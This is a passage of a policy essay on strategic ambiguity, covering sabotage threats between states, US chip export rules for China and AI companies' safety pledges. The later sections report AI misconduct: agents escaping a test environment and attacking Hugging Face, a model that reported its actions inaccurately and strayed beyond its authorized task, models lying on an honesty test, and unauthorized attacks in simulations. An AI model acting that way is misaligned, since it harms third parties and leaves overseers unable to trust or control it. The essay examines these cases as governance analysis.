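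The legal comparison leaves out the courts. Someone unsure whether their conduct is reasonable can look at past rulings, and a judge who is not a party to the dispute decides any case that follows. Over the years, rulings give "reasonable" a fairly settled meaning. Under MAIM, the state that feels threatened would decide for itself whether a rival had gone too far, and it might act before the rival could answer. American tax law also uses such terms, for example when it lets businesses deduct a "reasonable allowance" for salaries, although Hendrycks and Khoja say that tax law mostly avoids them and is fragile as a result.

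Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threat can be too vague. Threatening sabotage if a rival reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not shape anyone's expectations, because they consider that threshold "vacuous". People define AGI so differently that a government could claim at almost any time that a rival had reached it. They propose starting with loose red lines and clarifying them through detailed talks. If talks fail, the rival would learn from early acts of sabotage that it had crossed a line.

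That last idea is hard to reconcile with their claim that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. Fear of anonymous sabotage might discourage a project. But a rival that mistook the damage for a technical fault would not learn where the line was, and one that blamed the wrong country might retaliate against it.

Critics also doubt that the losses from sabotage would be large enough to deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state loses about as much by halting its own project as by having a rival disable it, so it might as well try. Abecassis adds that developers could usually recover. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, sabotage slowed each side's AI work but never stopped it, though he admits this is a small sample. He thinks rivals would have to threaten much wider attacks to deter a determined state, with a greater risk of war. Hendrycks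 and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even if the race went on, because it could steer a rival away from the riskiest methods, and a rival that spent heavily on protecting its data centres would have less left for research.

### Ambiguity without a partner to restrain

Much of the case for ambiguity over Taiwan does not apply to MAIM. MAIM has no protected partner, so there is no moral hazard for vagueness to reduce. Benson's answer to Schelling does not apply either, because a rival cannot attribute a vague threat to the need to restrain an ally and is more likely to see it as a lack of resolve.

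Some of the other arguments for vagueness still hold. A rival facing a vague threat does not know how far it can safely go, which matters a great deal when it advances in small steps. Vagueness also spares a leader from having to choose between attacking a nuclear power on doubtful intelligence and visibly backing down. The Ellsberg model, in which cautious governments plan for the worst, is less reassuring here than it was for Taiwan, because a government would hold back if it assumed the worst about its rival's response but attack if it assumed the worst about its rival's progress.

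Abecassis would move the red line back to things outsiders can count, such as advanced chip factories and large concentrations of computing power, even though this would delay some of AI's benefits. The United States already restricts access to chips, but by refusing to sell them rather than by threatening sabotage.

### Chip limits as clear lines

In October 2022 the Biden administration cut off China's access to high-end AI chips such as Nvidia's A100. The rules set technical limits, so a manufacturer could work out in advance whether it needed a licence to sell a chip. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China by slowing its leading chips just enough to stay within the limits. A year later, the government broadened the rules to cover processors built on the same designs, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Nvidia then produced the H20, a weaker chip made to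 fit the new limits.

Whether this defeated the policy depends on its purpose. If any additional computing power helps China's military, a chip just under the limit does much of the harm the limit was meant to prevent. But Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said American firms "can, will and should sell AI chips" to China while keeping the best ones for the United States and its allies. On her view, the rules were supposed to allow sales of chips like the H20.

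An export limit also differs from a red line between states because it binds the seller. Companies can lawfully sell chips under the limit, and selling a chip above it requires a licence rather than triggering a punishment of China. Companies had a strong incentive to design chips just under the limit, and the government could respond by changing it.

### Licences and bargaining

The Trump administration has been harder to predict. It stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, after intense lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers buy from China. The government then announced it would take 15% of the proceeds. Becher describes this as "toggling" between bans, tariffs and licences, not as strategic ambiguity. "Strategic ambiguity" fits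 only loosely, because it is hard to name a Chinese act that uncertainty about chip licences would prevent, and some of that uncertainty comes from disagreement inside the administration.

The government now decides case by case whether to license sales of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip. Officials approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House committee records reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

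Chinese policy also limits the trade. Beijing has warned companies against buying American chips, and it issues its own import licences case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had received their first deliveries. Each was understood to have American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. By then Chinese-made chips had taken over much of the market. This weakens American chips as a bargaining tool, because the United States gains little by offering something Beijing is pushing its companies to do without.

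Case-by-case decisions, unlike a technical limit, let officials consider who is buying a chip and why, and respond to a new product without rewriting the rules. But this discretion makes officials easier to pressure. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler had pushed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Frequent reversals also make American supply look unreliable, which gives Chinese buyers another reason to prefer domestic chips. A fixed limit would let both sides plan, but it would also let companies design chips to fit within it, as Nvidia did with the H20.

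On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on chip exports to data centres abroad. Chinese companies that cannot import a chip may still be able to rent one remotely. The new rule restricts exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing capacity to companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), which cites CNN. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had challenged Lutnick over chip policy earlier that month. Officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026).

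Unless officials attach a number to "significant volumes", the phrase is about as vague as Obama's "whole bunch" of chemical weapons. But vagueness does less harm in a licensing rule, because an unsure company can apply for a licence and get an answer before it ships anything. A wrong answer leads to a lost sale, which is much less serious than a war.

The threat to withhold chips is also more credible than a threat of sabotage, because the United States has already withheld them at little risk to itself. But if Washington will relax a limit in exchange for magnets, Beijing has reason to doubt that national security required the limit, and to ask what else would persuade Washington to relax its limits.

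### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The statement is clear about the principle, but it is not a red line because it provides no way to check compliance and no penalty for violations.

After the September 2026 summit in Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Some have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". It is unclear which kinds of incident it would cover or what notice each side would give, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

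A government that suspected a dangerous project could use the channel to ask about it before acting, which might prevent some of Arnold's false alarms. Vagueness about when to call matters little, since an unnecessary call does almost no harm. The harder problem is that a government close to a breakthrough, or one that had lost control of a system, might prefer not to call.

The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese State Council's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still uses "AI". If American officials use "super intelligence" for every AI system, a warning to China not to build superintelligence would be as empty as one about AGI.

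Before the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent said the United States wanted a way for the two countries to notify each other of risks, and an exchange on standards for testing models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders agreed on such guardrails at the meeting. Other coverage gives less sign of such an agreement. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said the two governments would find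 it easier to make progress on farm trade than on AI or chip controls.

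## Safety pledges by AI companies

Companies also have to decide how precise to be when they promise to limit their own conduct. Many AI developers have published a frontier safety framework, which describes the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. These frameworks often contain if-then commitments, which are pledges to apply stated safeguards or pause if a model reaches a stated capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found capability thresholds, the "if" half of such a pledge, in nine of 12 companies' policies.

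A company makes a safety pledge to restrict its own behaviour, unlike a government that makes a threat to change someone else's. The company usually decides whether a model has crossed the pledge's threshold, and it can rewrite the pledge. Pledges, like many threats, are hard to carry out, because a company that pauses may lose customers to rivals that do not. The company itself benefits from the loopholes Schelling warned about, and outsiders who might object often cannot see its test results, which is also a problem for MAIM's red lines.

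A pledge also has several audiences, who want different things from it. Staff and customers may want a firm promise. Governments may use it as a model for laws, or as a reason not to pass any. If rivals expect a company to pause regardless of what they do, they can overtake it, but a pledge to pause only if they also show restraint gives them some reason to hold back. A vaguely worded pledge lets a company reassure all these groups while keeping its choice open, which makes it a form of strategic ambiguity.

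### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its progress outpaced its ability to follow the required safety procedures. The same document allowed the board to change the policy, including the promise to pause, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors.

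Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because Anthropic did not yet know which safeguards such models would need. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped the policy would push its own staff to build safeguards in time, lead rivals to adopt similar policies, and create agreed points at which governments would act. The first two hopes partly came true. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy, and Anthropic put ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025. Governments moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped.

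Anthropic changed the policy several times, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this change minor. Even so, a company that can narrow a pledge just as it takes effect has more freedom than the original wording suggests.

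Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause if the company could not meet the required safeguards. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals and grades its own progress towards them. It also issues Risk Reports every three to six months, which outside experts must review in some circumstances. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that Anthropic could still choose to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.2 let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

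Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and no company could meet some of the higher requirements alone. It cited a RAND report's finding that protecting a model from the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining ASL-4 loosely enough to meet easily, but said this would have defeated the purpose.

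Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as quoted in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic gave in to this pressure. But a company that must stop work if it finds danger has a strong reason not to find any, and if it does stop, less careful companies may take the lead. On this view, regular reports that explain the risks are more useful than a promise that distorts the tests. The argument's weakness is that a company can publish an honest report and still release the model.

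Critics reply that people had taken the pledge as unconditional. Gallagher summarizes it as a promise to add the required safeguards or pause, with no exception for what rivals do. If Anthropic was unwilling to stop while others continued, it could have said so from the start, as allies do when they promise to defend a partner only if it did not start the war. People who joined the company or supported similar laws because of the pledge now have reason to trust the company's next pledge less.

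Anthropic had a loosely worded condition of this kind before version 3.0. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) quotes a clause under which Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent protections. OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025, "we may adjust our requirements", which applied if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it. Because the companies wrote only "might" and "may", they did not tell rivals what would follow if they showed restraint, so the clauses gave rivals little reason to show it.

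A firmer condition would also have problems. The company would decide whether its rivals had been reckless, just as a president would decide whether Taipei had broken the terms of dual clarity. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could fall across the industry if companies measure risk against their competitors.

### The dispute over OpenAI's wording

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for three kinds of dangerous capability. The safeguards OpenAI requires for a model with High cybersecurity capability include some against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI requires these for "large-scale internal deployment", when its own staff use the model widely.

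In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had classed as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to apply the misalignment safeguards it had pledged. According to Gallagher, who describes the group's findings, OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. OpenAI answered that the wording of the pledge was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

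The text gives OpenAI's reading only a little support. The column of required safeguards contains no condition about autonomy. The phrase "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in the neighbouring column, which describes the risks, and could be read either as limiting the safeguards or as explaining why they matter. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary written before the dispute, found the wording a little unclear but concluded that High cybersecurity capability "probably" triggered the safeguards, the same reading the critics later adopted.

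OpenAI's reading also means that a safeguard may never apply if it depends on a positive test result and no good test exists. The company said it had no robust way to test for long-range autonomy, so it could not show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this capability. OpenAI has been more cautious elsewhere. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes treating models as having crossed a threshold when the company could not rule this out.

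No outside body had the authority to decide who was right. OpenAI had written the clause, interpreted it and judged its own compliance, and the critics could only publish their disagreement. A company can choose to interpret an unclear rule against itself, as Anthropic did in 2024 when it listed a possible breach of an ambiguous clause among its shortfalls. But that possible breach concerned a change to one of its tests, which was much less damaging to admit than a mistake in releasing a major product.

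The disputed safeguards dealt with a real danger. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. This doesn't show that a stricter reading of the clause in February would have prevented the attack.

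A month later, OpenAI faced the most demanding commitment in its framework. If a model reached the Critical threshold, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. It paused some training and announced that it would rewrite the framework. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, classed the model as Critical and described stronger safeguards for its release.

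OpenAI can fairly say that it kept this promise, since the halt was only supposed to last until it had specified the safeguards. But it had not said in advance how strong they would have to be, so it could set the standard itself and end the halt. Still, the new safeguards required spending, which is harder to fake than a promise. Constantin reports that the additional monitoring uses about 20% more computing power.

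### What outsiders can predict

These disputes reflect a wider problem with how companies write their frameworks. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice already in use for each criterion would score 51% overall and 54% on safeguards and monitoring, so companies could be much more specific without inventing new practices.

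An assessment of 12 AI company safety frameworks concluded that vague commitments made it hard to predict what companies would do or to tell whether they had kept their word. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. xAI, for example, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". The frameworks are clearer about procedure, and nine of the 12 earned at least half marks for explaining how the company decides whether to go ahead. Outsiders can often learn who will make that decision, but not what evidence would lead them to stop.

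The study scored what companies had written, not whether they followed it. Anthropic ranked first but removed its commitment to pause about two months later.

Precise wording does not guarantee compliance either. In August 2025 xAI pledged not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied 49% of the time. As with Nvidia's chips for China, a published limit gives a company a figure to stay just under, though this result alone does not prove that xAI aimed for it. The limit still helped outsiders, because Gallagher could compare it with the test result and xAI had to defend an exception in public.

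### Uncertain tests

Some of the vagueness in these pledges comes from real uncertainty about what models can do. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But passing them does not prove that the models would help someone make a weapon. Laboratory trials would be better evidence, but they take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

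Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but admitted that such judgments were "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

That promise shows that a company can state clearly what it will do when its tests cannot settle whether a model is dangerous. Better tests would reduce uncertainty about a model's biological skills, but they would not clarify the phrase "may consider", which leaves the company's own choice open. Uncertainty and deliberate vagueness are harder to separate for models that nobody has built yet. Anthropic chose to leave ASL-4 undefined, but it also had good reason to doubt that it could pick the right safeguards so early.

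### Laws based on companies' own frameworks

Some governments now require companies to follow the frameworks they publish. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow in January 2027. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Specific promises are easier to break, so the law gives companies a reason to promise little.

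Two leading companies have acted in line with this incentive. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law. Gallagher writes that the framework sets out levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, and that the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary.

OpenAI's two documents can be compared more closely because they describe the most dangerous level of cybersecurity capability in almost identical words. The voluntary *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt development of a model at that level until the company has specified safeguards. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and European rules. The section on safety mitigations commits the company to "appropriate" measures that reduce risks to "acceptable levels". It rules out deploying a model whose risks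 are too high, but leaves OpenAI to decide what is acceptable.

This is good evidence that companies promise less in a document that regulators can enforce, but weaker evidence that the law made their pledges vaguer overall. Many frameworks were vague before SB 53 took effect, and both companies kept their voluntary documents. OpenAI says that its voluntary framework goes beyond legal requirements and needs to change as the science does. The fines are also tiny for companies of this size, so lawsuits and bad publicity may worry them more. SB 53 doesn't prescribe standards, which the policy analyst Dean Ball thinks may be a strength because the technology changes too quickly for lawmakers to write good ones. Gallagher would instead have an independent body write the standards, as in accounting.

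Courts may come to interpret some pledges. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. The caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. If California wins, a company will not be able to avoid liability simply by keeping its legally required framework vague, because its other public statements about safety could also count against it. That would make false reassurance riskier, but it might also lead companies to say less.

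### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). One measured whether the model stayed within its authorized task, and the other whether it reported its actions accurately.

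OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is evidence that companies will sometimes put safety ahead of a launch. It came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) considers the suspicion that OpenAI was seeking publicity, but notes that investors had been reacting badly to safety concerns.

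OpenAI's decision is weaker evidence that written pledges work. The 2025 Preparedness Framework sets its High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities, not for whether a model is honest or follows instructions. OpenAI seems to have used its discretion to be more cautious than those thresholds required, and Anthropic reserved a similar freedom for itself in version 3.1 of its policy. But outsiders could not have predicted OpenAI's decision from the thresholds, and they cannot use it to predict what OpenAI will do next time.

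Requiring a model to be as safe as its predecessor is also a weak standard if the predecessor was unsafe. On the day of the announcement, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it, because its competitors have strong financial reasons to decide differently.
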